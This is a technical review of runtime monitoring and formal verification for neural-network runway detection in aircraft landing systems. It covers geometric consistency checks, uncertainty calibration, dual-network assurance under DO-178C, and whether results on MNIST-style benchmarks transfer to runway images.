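Checking each estimate in flight has two advantages over a safety argument about the network alone. The check can use facts that are not in the image, such as the surveyed length and width of the runway. It can also be a short conventional program, which engineers can trace to requirements and test under DO-178C. Aircraft computers already compare redundant instruments and discard one that disagrees with the others, so regulators are used to this kind of argument.

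### What a monitor can watch

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a runway detector trained on LARD and ran them one after another:

- The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone before the image reaches the network. It needs a position from another source, such as GPS.
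- The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. If each of the four limits excludes 1% of ordinary images, the monitor rejects up to 4% of them.
- The third looks at the numbers in the network's last layer before its output. Beforehand, the team recorded these numbers for correct detections and enclosed them in a set of boxes. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside the boxes.

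The third monitor is needed because a network can fail on an image that looks ordinary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would stop. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because those occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred or brightened versions of familiar ones, and it rejected many images the classifier got right. The percentages come from tests on small everyday photographs, but the reasoning applies to any network.

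Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong answers it stops. They call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the network gives a wrong answer for it. Dario and colleagues follow this advice by measuring how much danger the monitor removes, how much remains, and how often it throws away a good result. They count an image as wrong if the detector misses a runway or draws a false box, and they require an IoU of 0.7 for a box to count as correct.

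### Corners with stated uncertainties

A monitor can also test whether the network's output makes sense. Valentin, Katz and colleagues at Stanford and Airbus built such a test for runway corners in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025). They first had to make the network estimate the likely size of its own errors.

Their network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels that contains the whole runway. For each runway corner, it produces a coarse grid of scores and uses a soft argmax to predict the position, which means it turns the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the grid positions. The predicted corner can therefore fall between pixels even though the grid is coarse. A separate output gives a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate, so every prediction is a normal distribution centred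 on $\mu$, the predicted coordinate.

No label gives the right value of $\sigma$, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. For a true coordinate $y$, the training penalty is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

A small $\sigma$ makes the first term very large if the prediction is wrong. A large $\sigma$ shrinks the first term but raises the second. On average, the penalty is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the typical size of the error.

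The team trained on 10,093 LARD images and validated on 1,261. They used three standard image networks to compare the soft argmax with a common alternative, a fully connected layer that computes the coordinates directly.

| Image network | Mean error, fully connected layer | Mean error, soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 px | 0.80 px |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 px | 0.65 px |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 px | 0.50 px |

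All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. The reported errors are probably lower than they would be on runways outside the training set, because the team seems to have split the images at random. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all images of a runway on the same side of their split. The team also cropped the images as if the runway finder never failed.

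The stated uncertainties are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning they match how often errors of each size occur. About 68% of true coordinates should lie within one $\sigma$ of the prediction, and about 95% within two. More exactly, for every probability $\rho$, the true value should fall below the predicted distribution's $\rho$-quantile in a share $\rho$ of cases. Valentin and colleagues plotted the observed shares against the predicted shares for the ResNet18 version, and the curve was close to the ideal diagonal. The network was slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing every $\sigma$ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

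Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The predictions also have to be sharp, with a small $\sigma$ where the image allows it. Here the typical $\sigma$ was about one pixel.

The calibration curve also describes an average over validation images. In fog or at an unusual airport, the network may output a small $\sigma$ for a corner estimate that is badly wrong. Valentin and colleagues therefore do not use the size of $\sigma$ as the alarm.

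### The runway's known shape as a check

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a check used in satellite navigation, has been adapted to check a vision system's estimates in flight. A satellite receiver has four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites to calculate its position. With a fifth, it can test whether all the measured distances are consistent with one position, and if they aren't, at least one distance is wrong.

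Four runway corners likewise give eight coordinates for six unknowns, leaving two spare measurements. Any four image points that form an ordinary four-sided outline could show some parallelogram in space. They can show the runway only if that parallelogram has right angles and the correct ratio of length to width. The check uses the two spare measurements to test these two conditions.

The program finds the pose that best fits the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large $\sigma$. It then projects the surveyed corners back into the image from that pose and adds up the squared differences, each divided by its variance:

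$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left[ \frac{(x_k - \tilde{x}_k)^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2} + \frac{(y_k - \tilde{y}_k)^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2} \right]$$

Here $(x_k, y_k)$ is a predicted corner and $(\tilde{x}_k, \tilde{y}_k)$ the projected one. If the errors really follow the predicted normal distributions and are independent, $s$ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and

$$P(s > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

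A threshold of $t = 9.2$ therefore rejects 1% of good estimates. (The algorithm as printed in the paper has the final comparison the wrong way round, but the text describes the usual test.)

To test this, Valentin and colleagues took an error they had seen the network make, placing the far end of the runway 184 m too close, and imposed it on every validation image. The values of $s$ for the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal values, which closely followed the predicted distribution. The researchers tested only this kind and size of fault, and they report no false-alarm or missed-fault rate.

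### Wrong corners that fit

The check cannot detect wrong corners that together fit a different pose. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated. With the LARD 2.0 camera, for example, if all four corners move five pixels to one side, a pose turned by a third of a degree fits them almost perfectly.

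Mistaking a parallel runway for the target is more dangerous. If the two have the same dimensions, the detected corners form a perfectly consistent runway, and $s$ stays small while the computed position is hundreds of metres off. Even if the lengths differ, $s$ may stay small. Seen from 1,000 m, a parallel runway 3,600 m long instead of 3,000 m would raise $s$ by less than 1.

The check can also miss an error in a single corner. The following values come from a geometric calculation for a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long, with the aircraft lined up 1,000 m before the threshold, the LARD 2.0 camera, and a $\sigma$ of one pixel for every coordinate. The other three corners have no error.

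| One corner wrong by 10 pixels | Value of $s$ | Result with a threshold of 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Near corner, outwards | 0.1 | Passes; distance 200 m too short, height about a quarter too low |
| Near corner, up or down | 3 | Passes; bank angle wrong by about 13° |
| Far corner, outwards | 50 | Caught |
| Far corner, up or down | 47 | Caught |

Errors in the near corners mostly pass the check because those corners determine most of the pose by themselves. In the first row, the wrong corner makes the near end look wider, so the best-fitting distance drops from 1,000 m to 800 m. The far end would then be 3,800 m away instead of 4,000 m, which makes it only half a pixel wider, so almost nothing in the image conflicts with the wrong distance.

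By the same calculation, placing the far end 184 m too close gives an $s$ of about 0.1, or about 1 if the camera has three times the resolution. Values this small are hard to reconcile with the clear separation in the experiment. Short runways and close views would produce larger values, but the paper does not break the results down by runway length or distance, so the cause of the separation is unclear.

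This weakness comes from using four corners with no other information, and engineers can add more. An aircraft's inertial sensors measure bank far more accurately than 13 degrees, so they would expose the second row at once. Additional keypoints also help. The Boeing network in the verification studies locates 16, which give 32 measurements for the same six unknowns, although the markings they depend on are visible only at shorter range. Satellite navigation systems deal with weak geometry by computing a protection level, a limit on how large an undetected position error could be, and Beyer Bruvik and colleagues have applied that idea to runway images.

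### Looking inside the network

A year later, Valentin and colleagues proposed a monitor that uses the network's internal features. In their reading of EASA's guidance, developers should monitor a system's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation, but there has been no practical way to monitor the last of these. They wanted to check whether the network had found things like runway edges and markings before trusting the corners it predicted.

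For this they used a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and keeps a separate list of numbers for each one. Theirs has 16 by 16 patches with 384 numbers each. A small soft-argmax layer turns these numbers into runway corner positions. They trained it on images from four LARD v2 sources and painted a small coloured square into the corner of each image to indicate the left, right or centre runway where there was a choice. The mean error in the runway corner positions was 1.6 pixels on the training images and 4.4 on the test images. The median test error was 1.9 pixels, so a minority of very poor estimates accounts for much of the mean.

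The 384 numbers have no individual meaning. Valentin and colleagues assume that the network represents each feature, such as a runway edge, as a direction in the space of those numbers, and that only a few features are present in any one patch. They looked for a list of directions $d_1, \dots, d_{512}$, which they call atoms, such that every patch $z$ is approximately a sum of a few of them:

$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512}\, d_{512}, \qquad \text{with at most 8 of the } x_j \text{ not zero}$$

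The sparse dictionary learning algorithm alternates between choosing the best few atoms for each patch and adjusting the atoms to fit the patches better. The learned dictionary explained over 90% of the variation in a held-out batch.

They then divided the atoms into content and style. The four sources show the same task with different colours and textures, so an atom for runway edges should be active about equally often in all of them, and an atom for one simulator's grass should not. For each atom, they computed the share of each source's patches in which it is active, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. An atom active in 4%, 4%, 5% and 5% of patches scores 0.11, while one active in 16%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5% scores about 1.5. They classed atoms below the median score as content and those above it as style.

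For a "slightly curated" selection of atoms, the pictures that activated them most strongly support the labels. Content atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while style atoms responded to rendering artefacts and textures. About 82% of the final layer's reliance was on content atoms. However, an otherwise identical network trained from scratch scored 80% despite a much larger median error of 3.2 pixels, so this percentage is a poor guide to accuracy.

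The labels also have limits. Splitting at the median always labels half the atoms as content, however bad the network is. Atoms that represent a flaw shared by all four sources, such as the clear skies Valentin and colleagues mention, count as content too. An atom can have similar overall shares across the sources but respond to different objects in each. Since LARD v2 renders the same poses in every source, a stricter test could compare the atoms patch by patch.

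The monitor combines the patches that contributed most to the corner positions and checks which atoms are active in the result. Each active atom can only add to the score, and if none are active, the monitor rejects the image by default. Training sets most of the atoms' weights to zero. In the version the paper highlights, an average of 34 of the 512 atoms kept nonzero weights, and 78% of these were content atoms, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

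Valentin and colleagues call an image out-of-model-scope if it lacks the content features the network relies on. This is narrower than the 2022 definition, which covers any input that leads to a wrong answer. They built their test set from LARD v2 test images. The acceptable examples were ordinary crops containing the runway, and the unacceptable ones were crops from the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame. They trained the monitor on 70% of these crops and evaluated it on the rest.

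The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this test. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable example scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

The result shows that a few dozen readable features are usually enough to tell whether the target runway is in the picture, but not that the monitor can recognise a wrong corner when the runway is there, which is the error that would mislead an autopilot. A parallel runway has edges and markings too, so the same atoms should be active if the coloured square is wrong. An AUROC of 0.96 also does not imply a low error rate. If both groups of scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that rejected 1% of the acceptable crops would let through about 44% of the unacceptable ones.

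When the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can see which features were missing and look at examples of them, which is a practical advantage over most other monitors.

### Two different networks

A second network can also provide the check. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center tried this with a system that reads airport signs during taxiing. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe three versions that use the same network but need different assurance levels:

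| Use | Effect of an error | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to the pilot | Minor, since the pilot can still see the sign | D |
| Warns the pilot and can brake the aircraft | More serious, though the pilot can override it | C |
| Steers an aircraft with no pilot | Possible entry onto an active runway | B or A |

The first version used one YOLO detector, 500 images from the FlightGear simulator and about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. The detector found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test set. Its developers concluded that the system could meet every applicable objective of DO-178C at level D, because that level mainly requires tests against written requirements.

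Level C adds objectives that a network cannot meet directly, such as tracing its detailed design to requirements and measuring how much of that design the tests exercise. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) therefore addresses these objectives through the system's architecture. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues then built a system, described in *Runway Sign Classifier*, with two networks, each developed to level D, and a conventional program that compares their outputs.

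The team made the two networks as different as they could. A different person wrote the second one, with a different design and in another programming language, and its training images came from X-Plane instead of FlightGear. The comparison program forwards the first network's result only if both networks report the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Of the 23 additional objectives examined, the team met 14 directly, covered four by testing the networks instead of the final onboard code, and used the two-network architecture to justify the remaining five.

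Those five objectives depend on the networks rarely making the same mistake, and Dmitriev and colleagues did not measure how often they do. Using different programmers and languages protects against programming errors, but much less against a sign that is hard to read in fog, where both networks may fail for the same reason. Two landing networks that receive the same wrong runway selection would also agree on the wrong runway.

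The comparison was also lenient. The team set the minimum IoU at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of the same size can be half a width apart and still have an IoU of 0.33. That may be good enough for reading a sign, but on a runway 40 pixels wide, the networks' boxes could be 20 pixels apart and still pass.

The studies support moving a taxiing aid from level D to level C. They do not reach level A, which a landing network may need. Dmitriev and colleagues left the most critical version of their system to future work. A satellite or inertial position would probably be a more independent check on a camera than a second network given the same image.

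### Rejecting a good estimate

If a lenient error threshold is tightened, the monitor rejects more good estimates. At 140 knots, an aircraft takes about 80 seconds to fly from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, which gives about 2,400 images at 30 images a second. If the geometric check rejects 1% of good estimates, it will raise about 24 false alarms on every approach.

If errors in successive images were independent, engineers would have to raise the threshold for $s$ from 9.2 to about 29 to limit false alarms to one approach in a thousand. In the earlier example, a far corner could then be almost 8 pixels too far out before the check raised an alarm, up from about 4. The far end of the runway is only 10 pixels wide.

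This threshold also depends heavily on calibration. If every predicted $\sigma$ is too small by the 20% correction that Valentin and colleagues suggest, the false-alarm rate rises from one approach in a thousand to about one in eleven. By their formula, slight underconfidence leads to fewer alarms and more missed faults, because a larger $\sigma$ makes $s$ smaller. They nevertheless recommend slight underconfidence, saying that it keeps the check sensitive but causes more false alarms.

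The consequences of a false alarm depend on height. Five kilometres out, the crew has more than a minute to switch to another source of guidance or break off the approach. Just above the runway, the usual response is to climb away, but a jet engine needs several seconds to reach full thrust and the aircraft keeps sinking at first, so a monitor that rejects a correct estimate at that point creates a hazard. Navigation engineers therefore set separate limits for undetected errors (integrity) and for guidance that drops out partway through an operation (continuity). The sign reader's 95% availability is acceptable during taxiing because a pilot can manage without the occasional sign, but it would not be an adequate continuity target for the last seconds of a landing.

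A navigation filter can reduce the problem by ignoring a rejected image and relying on the inertial sensors until the next good image. The system would then raise an alarm only after several rejections in a row. This works well against isolated errors, but successive images show the same runway in the same light, so one cause can easily spoil a whole series. Waiting also delays the response to a real fault, and at 140 knots the aircraft covers 36 m in half a second.

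The geometric check also stops working late in the approach. Three visible corners leave no spare measurements, so some pose fits them even if they are wrong. Once both near corners have left the image, the two far ones cannot determine the pose. A design that relies on this check near the ground would need other measurements, such as the runway's edge lines, inertial attitude or radar altitude.

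## Do results on simple image benchmarks carry over to runways?

Researchers usually first test new methods for proving properties of neural networks, or for monitoring them, on small public image sets such as MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). A developer of a landing system needs to know whether the ranking of methods, the size of disturbance a network tolerates, and the computing time will carry over to runways. The few studies that test the same methods on both benchmark and runway images suggest that the best method on digits also does best on runways, but that the tolerated disturbance and computing time change a great deal.

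| Image set | Image size | Task | Where the label comes from | Recorded for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | Name one of 10 digits | Human judgement | The digit |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | Name one of 10 kinds of object | Human judgement | The kind of object |
| GTSRB | Varies; often cut to about 30 × 30, colour | Name one of 43 signs | Human judgement | The sign |
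| LARD v2 | 1,024 × 1,024, colour | Draw a box around each runway | Calculation from the pose and the runway corners | Six pose values, runway, date and time |

An MNIST image has 784 numbers, while a LARD v2 image has more than three million. Bougacha and colleagues chose the larger size so that a runway is still recognisable at 6,000 m.

The consequences of errors also differ. In the three classification sets, an answer is right or wrong, and every wrong answer counts the same. A misread digit on an envelope sends a letter astray. A misread speed limit is more serious, though a driver or a map may correct it. A runway detector's errors vary in size, and a one-pixel error can be harmless or dangerous depending on its direction and the distance to the runway. An accuracy of 99% on digits therefore has no direct equivalent in landing.

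### Counting the possible images

Runway images are larger than images of handwritten digits, but their geometry is easier to specify. For a given runway and camera, the six known numbers that describe the pose determine the position of every runway corner in the image. There is no agreed set of parameters for generating a handwritten digit. Slant, stroke width and the writer's habits all matter, and MNIST records none of them. With 256 grey levels per pixel, about $10^{1888}$ images of 28 by 28 pixels are possible, and no formula identifies the ones that show a seven.

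Small images can also have known parameters if a program generates them. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2024) introduces such a benchmark, with only 40 numbers per example and 4,000 training examples. LARD differs from MNIST in this respect because engineers generated its images instead of collecting them.

A grid of ten values for each of the six pose numbers has a million poses per runway, or about a billion for all 980 runways, before any change in light or weather. The faster image sources each took about 15 hours to render the roughly 29,400 poses of LARD v2. At that rate, rendering the full grid would take each source about 57 years.

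When a camera turns without moving, a simple formula converts the old image into the new one, whatever the shape of the scene, as Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. An engineer would therefore need to render only one image at each of the thousand positions for each runway, with a wider view than the camera's, and could calculate the images for the thousand attitudes from it. The 980,000 renderings would take about three weeks.

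A grid with ten steps per parameter is feasible but very coarse. Over the 48-degree yaw range, neighbouring values are about five degrees apart. A step that size moves the runway by almost 80 pixels, which is twice the runway's width in the image at 1,000 m. One-pixel steps in just yaw and pitch would require about 250,000 combinations of the two instead of 100, raising the total to 2.5 billion poses per runway.

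Light and weather multiply the count again, by a hundred if there are ten sun positions and ten levels of haze. Worn paint, tyre marks, snow and the surrounding fields have no agreed list of values, so in this respect a runway is as open-ended as handwriting. But because the pose is known, an engineer can state which geometry the images leave out, whereas nobody can list what MNIST leaves out.

### Box overlap on digits and on runways

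VerifIoU, a verifier from 2024, is one of the few tools that their developers have tried on both simple image benchmarks and runway images. It tests whether a predicted box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box under every permitted change to an image. It first uses bound propagation to find a range for each of the four box coordinates, then uses those ranges to calculate a range for the IoU.

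The second step is easy to do badly. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the same height and left edge but a right edge somewhere between 7 and 13. The IoU is lowest when the edge is at 7, where it is 0.7. A program that handles each operation separately finds an overlap of 7 to 10 pixels and a predicted width of 7 to 13. It concludes that the two boxes could together cover as much as $13 + 10 - 7 = 16$ pixels, so the IoU could be as low as

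$$\frac{7}{16} \approx 0.44$$

This case cannot occur, because the same edge would have to be at both 7 and 13. The box fails the test even though its IoU never falls below 0.7. VerifIoU avoids this error by calculating the IoU only for the finite set of boxes that can give its highest or lowest value, which gives the exact range for the given coordinates.

Its developers used two small networks, one for digits and one for runways, that each output the coordinates of a single box. The digit network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and the runway network had three. For the digit images, they pasted MNIST digits at random places on a black background of 90 by 90 pixels. For the runway images, they took 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, viewed from between about 600 m and 2,000 m from the runway, and shrank them to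 256 by 256 pixels.

They combined both ways of calculating the IoU with several kinds of bound propagation. They never proved anything with plain intervals. The table compares two better kinds, CROWN and the faster but looser CROWN-IBP, for noise of up to 0.0004 in every pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a tenth of a grey level.

| Bounds on the coordinates | IoU calculation | Digits verified | Runways verified |
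|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | Operation by operation | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | Operation by operation | 0% | 25% |
| CROWN-IBP | Exact | 36% | 8% |
| CROWN | Exact | 67% | 97% |

The same combination performs best on both sets, so a developer who chose the best method on digits would also have chosen the best of these methods for runways. The two middle rows swap places, however. The exact IoU calculation mattered more than better bounds on the network for digits under this noise, but less for runways.

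The percentages themselves do not carry over. The runway network unexpectedly did better than the digit network at the same noise, and the gap widened at 0.0006, where the verifier passed 75% of the runways and 8% of the digits. The brightness results were similar. The verifier passed 92% of the digits for a shift of 0.001, and 86% of the runways for a shift six times as large. These results do not show that runways are easier, because the networks, image sizes and box sizes all differ. The noise percentages are also consistent with samples of 39 digits and 36 runways, in which one image changes the percentage by almost three points.

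As for computing time, nearly all of it went into the bounds on the coordinates, and the exact IoU calculation added a negligible amount.

The most useful result came from a single landing approach, where a brightness shift of 0.002 (half a grey level) gave a much lower guaranteed IoU when the aircraft was far from the runway. In one image it fell to 0.34. Geometry explains at least part of this, because moving a box by the same number of pixels lowers its IoU much more when the box is small and distant. The digit images could not show this effect because every digit's true box was the same size.

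The 0.34 is a calculated lower limit, so the real worst case may be milder. But "far" here means less than 2,000 m, and a LARD v2 approach starts at 6,000 m.

### Larger detectors

The two networks in this comparison were toy models that output a box's four coordinates directly. A real detector compares the image with thousands of standard boxes, called anchors. For each anchor, it outputs a confidence score and four offsets, and a formula computes the final box from the offsets. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of proof to such detectors.

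The difficulty is similar to the one with the IoU. Suppose the offsets put a box's centre between 48 and 52 and its width between 18 and 22. Its left edge then lies between 37 and 43, and its right edge between 57 and 63. A verifier that keeps only the ranges for the two edges must allow widths from 14 to 26. Brückner and colleagues keep the limits on centre and width and search within them for the extreme IoU, checking at most 169 candidate boxes.

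The experiment used four detectors. Three were trained on LARD images that each show one runway. The fourth, a small detector from a verification competition, was trained on everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC set. Each detector was tested on 50 images that it had handled correctly. The table gives the number of these images for which the answer was proved to stay correct under any brightness shift up to the stated size.

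| Detector and images | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.5 | Mean time at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, runways at 64 × 64 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 20 s |
| YOLOv3, runways at 128 × 128 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 191 s |
| SSD, runways at 128 × 128 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 731 s |
| YOLOv2, everyday photographs | 47 | 28 | 4 | 24 s |

At a shift of 0.3, the result for photographs of everyday objects lies between the results for the two runway detectors with 128-pixel images. The choice of detector therefore made more difference than whether the images showed runways or everyday objects, and an engineer could not have predicted either runway result from the photographs.

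The two YOLOv3 rows come closer to a controlled test, since only the image size changes. Brückner and colleagues found that the detector for larger images was much more accurate but easier to disturb, and its proofs took about ten times as long at the smallest shift in the table. Relying on results from small images would therefore have made the more accurate detector look unnecessarily fragile, or a full-size one look safer than it is. Part of the difference may come from selection, because a less accurate detector handles mainly the easier images correctly, so its 50 test images were probably easier too.

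The results for the largest brightness shifts also need some caution. The small YOLOv3 passed on 28 of 50 images even for a shift of 1.0, which would turn a real camera's picture completely white. The calculation apparently let pixel values rise above white, so the runway kept the contrast that a camera loses in glare.

These proofs still left out much of a landing. Brückner and colleagues replaced one type of layer in the networks to make them easier to verify, and considered only images with a single runway. Their method did find concrete failures, including one in which changing the image reduced the IoU of a runway's box from 0.89 to 0.11.

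### Moving the camera

Durand and colleagues, from the air-taxi company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, used the same method on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and LARD. They tested whether a classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves slightly. Noise limits describe such movements poorly, as the earlier proofs showed.

Their method treats the scene as flat, which suits a runway. A homography relates two camera views of a flat surface. It is a formula that converts each point in the old image into the matching point in the new one:

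$$H = K\left(R - \frac{1}{d}\, t\, n^\top\right) K^{-1}$$

Here $K$ describes the lens, $R$ and $t$ the camera's rotation and movement, and $n$ and $d$ the direction and distance of the surface. The program applies the inverse, $H^{-1}$, to find where each new pixel's value comes from in the old image. For example, if the camera turns by an angle $\psi$, the middle pixel of the new image takes its value from a point $f \tan\psi$ pixels to one side of the middle of the old image.

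As the camera turns from 0 to 5 degrees, each pixel's value follows a curve that depends only on the angle. The program encloses this curve between straight lines. Sampling could miss a peak between two samples, so the program also computes how fast the curve can change and shifts the lines outwards until no peak can lie beyond them. The verifier then has one unknown instead of thousands of independent pixels.

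Durand and colleagues took 100 test images from each public set and used networks from the same verification competition. For each set, the table gives the share of images with a proven answer for the first network they list.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
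| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Up or down, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Average time to enclose the pixel curves | 42 s | 31 min | 5 min |
| Average time to verify | 8 s | 41 s | 89 min |

The results do not carry over even among the three small sets. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, roll and sideways movement do the least harm. These movements only rotate or slant the image, and developers often include such changes in training. GTSRB has no proven cases, and 178 of its 600 checks ran out of time. Durand and colleagues point out that the traffic-sign networks also fail against simpler changes, so the lack of proven cases reflects these networks more than traffic signs.

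For LARD, they trained a classifier to detect whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They proved that the classifier's answer holds for 16% of test images when the camera moves by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when it turns by up to one degree, compared with 76% on MNIST for one degree of yaw.

This does not mean that a runway is 76 times as hard as a digit, because MNIST digits have no real camera or viewing distance. To apply the formula to MNIST, Durand and colleagues had to choose a focal length that produced reasonable changes. With a different focal length, one degree would have moved the digit by a different amount. The effect of moving one metre likewise depends on how far away the digit is assumed to be. For a runway, all these quantities have real values, so an aircraft engineer can use a proof about one degree or ten centimetres.

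The runway figures are also surprisingly low for such small movements. The team had shrunk the images to 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, with the LARD 2.0 camera, a one-degree turn moves the runway by half a pixel, and a 10 cm sideways step moves its near end by at most a hundredth of a pixel. The classifier used the first LARD set, but the order of magnitude should be similar. A classifier that fails 84% of the time under such a change would be extraordinarily sensitive.

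A more likely explanation is that the limits on the pixel values were too loose. On the public sets, the team accepted an error of 0.01 in the enclosing lines, which is two and a half grey levels. If they accepted the same error for LARD, it was larger than the actual change in most pixels. The classifier does not necessarily fail on an image without a proof, so the 16% is best read as a lower limit.

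The task also changed. All LARD images come from approaches, so they all contain a runway. Durand and colleagues therefore counted a runway as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and as not visible if it covered less than one, and they discarded the images in between. The classifier mostly learned to tell near approaches from distant ones. It still missed 26 of 187 visible runways and classified 36 of 469 invisible ones as visible. A landing system has to find the distant runways that this task labels as absent.

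### The dispute over small benchmarks

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a post on how to choose experiments in AI safety, recommends small image sets. It argues that a good idea should work at every scale, so a method meant for large systems should also work on MNIST's handwritten digits. Experiments on digits are also fast enough that the post's author trained 256 classifiers in 15 seconds on one graphics processor. The post describes three research projects that used digits. In two of them, digits gave early guidance before slow experiments on language models. In the third, the team had already found an effect in language models and used digits to check whether it was general. Several standard machine learning techniques also began with experiments on MNIST.

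The author admits that the assumption does not hold in general, and treats success on digits as at most a necessary condition for success on the real system. Anyone who presents a result on digits should also be able to explain how the method would apply to the real system and why it would work there.

A commenter on the post objects that MNIST is too easy. Logistic regression, a very simple statistical model, can solve it, so neural networks trained on it may do nothing interesting. Some good ideas show a benefit only on harder data, while other ideas work only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The commenter would use somewhat harder datasets, such as Fashion-MNIST or a reduced version of ImageNet, on which networks still train in seconds.

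This objection is weaker for proofs. Digits are easy to recognise, but proving properties of a network that recognises them is hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones. In the VerifIoU comparison, the four combinations ranged from 0% to 67% on digits.

An advantage on small networks can still disappear on larger ones. Brückner and colleagues made their limits on the IoU more than 50% tighter than VerifIoU's. On the SSD detector, this often eliminated more than 95% of the further case splitting when the limits were still wide. But each calculation took longer, and overall performance was about the same. Tighter limits helped VerifIoU so much partly because it did not split cases, so a loose limit ended the attempt.

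MNIST is even less useful for deciding which ideas to drop. The in-flight check that compares four corners with the runway's surveyed shape has no equivalent for handwritten digits, which have no surveyed shape. The approach cone has no equivalent either. A research group that pursued only what works on MNIST would discard the methods that benefit most from a runway's known geometry. The post does advise working directly on the real problem when its solution is understood or when the researcher cares about one particular system, and certifying a landing network fits the second case.

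For runway work, digit images are most useful for finding programming errors and for a first comparison of proof methods. A small set of generated runway images would be better for almost everything else, since it is nearly as easy to work with and retains the pose information.

### What shrinking a runway image removes

Shrinking LARD images does not automatically produce such a set. The table shows how wide a 45 m runway appears in LARD 2.0 camera images after they are shrunk to the sizes used in these studies.

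| Distance | 1,024 px | 256 px | 128 px | 64 px | 32 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 m | 39.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 280 m | 142.5 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

In a 128-pixel image, the runway is narrower than one pixel at the start of the approach. At 1,000 m, a one-pixel error in its width changes the estimated distance by about 170 m, compared with 24 m in the full image. In a 32-pixel image, the threshold stripes are shorter than one pixel at every distance from 6,000 m to 280 m, so the network cannot use them.

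Shrinking an image by averaging its pixels also reduces noise. Each pixel of a 32-pixel image combines 1,024 original ones, so random sensor noise that is independent from pixel to pixel becomes 32 times smaller. A proof for a given amount of noise in the small image therefore covers a much noisier camera than a proof for the same amount in the large image. This is useful, but the same averaging discards detail that the position estimate needs.

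Researchers shrink images because exact proofs on larger ones take too much computation. One alternative is to accept less certainty. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (2026) estimates the range of a detector's outputs from randomly disturbed images, then formally verifies that the final selection of boxes keeps the object for every output in that range. This works for YOLO detectors of practical size, but the guarantee is probabilistic. Brückner and colleagues call the method's certificates unsound even for small models, meaning that it can certify a detector that is not robust.

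Another option is to crop the image. At 6,000 m, a runway 3,000 m long covers only about 7 by 16 pixels of the full image, so a 32 by 32 pixel crop can contain all of it at full resolution. A verifier that handles images of this size could then check the corner network on distant runways, where each pixel matters most. The proof would not cover the detector that has to find the right crop, and the runway would no longer fit in the crop at close range.

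## Does performance on synthetic images hold on real flights?

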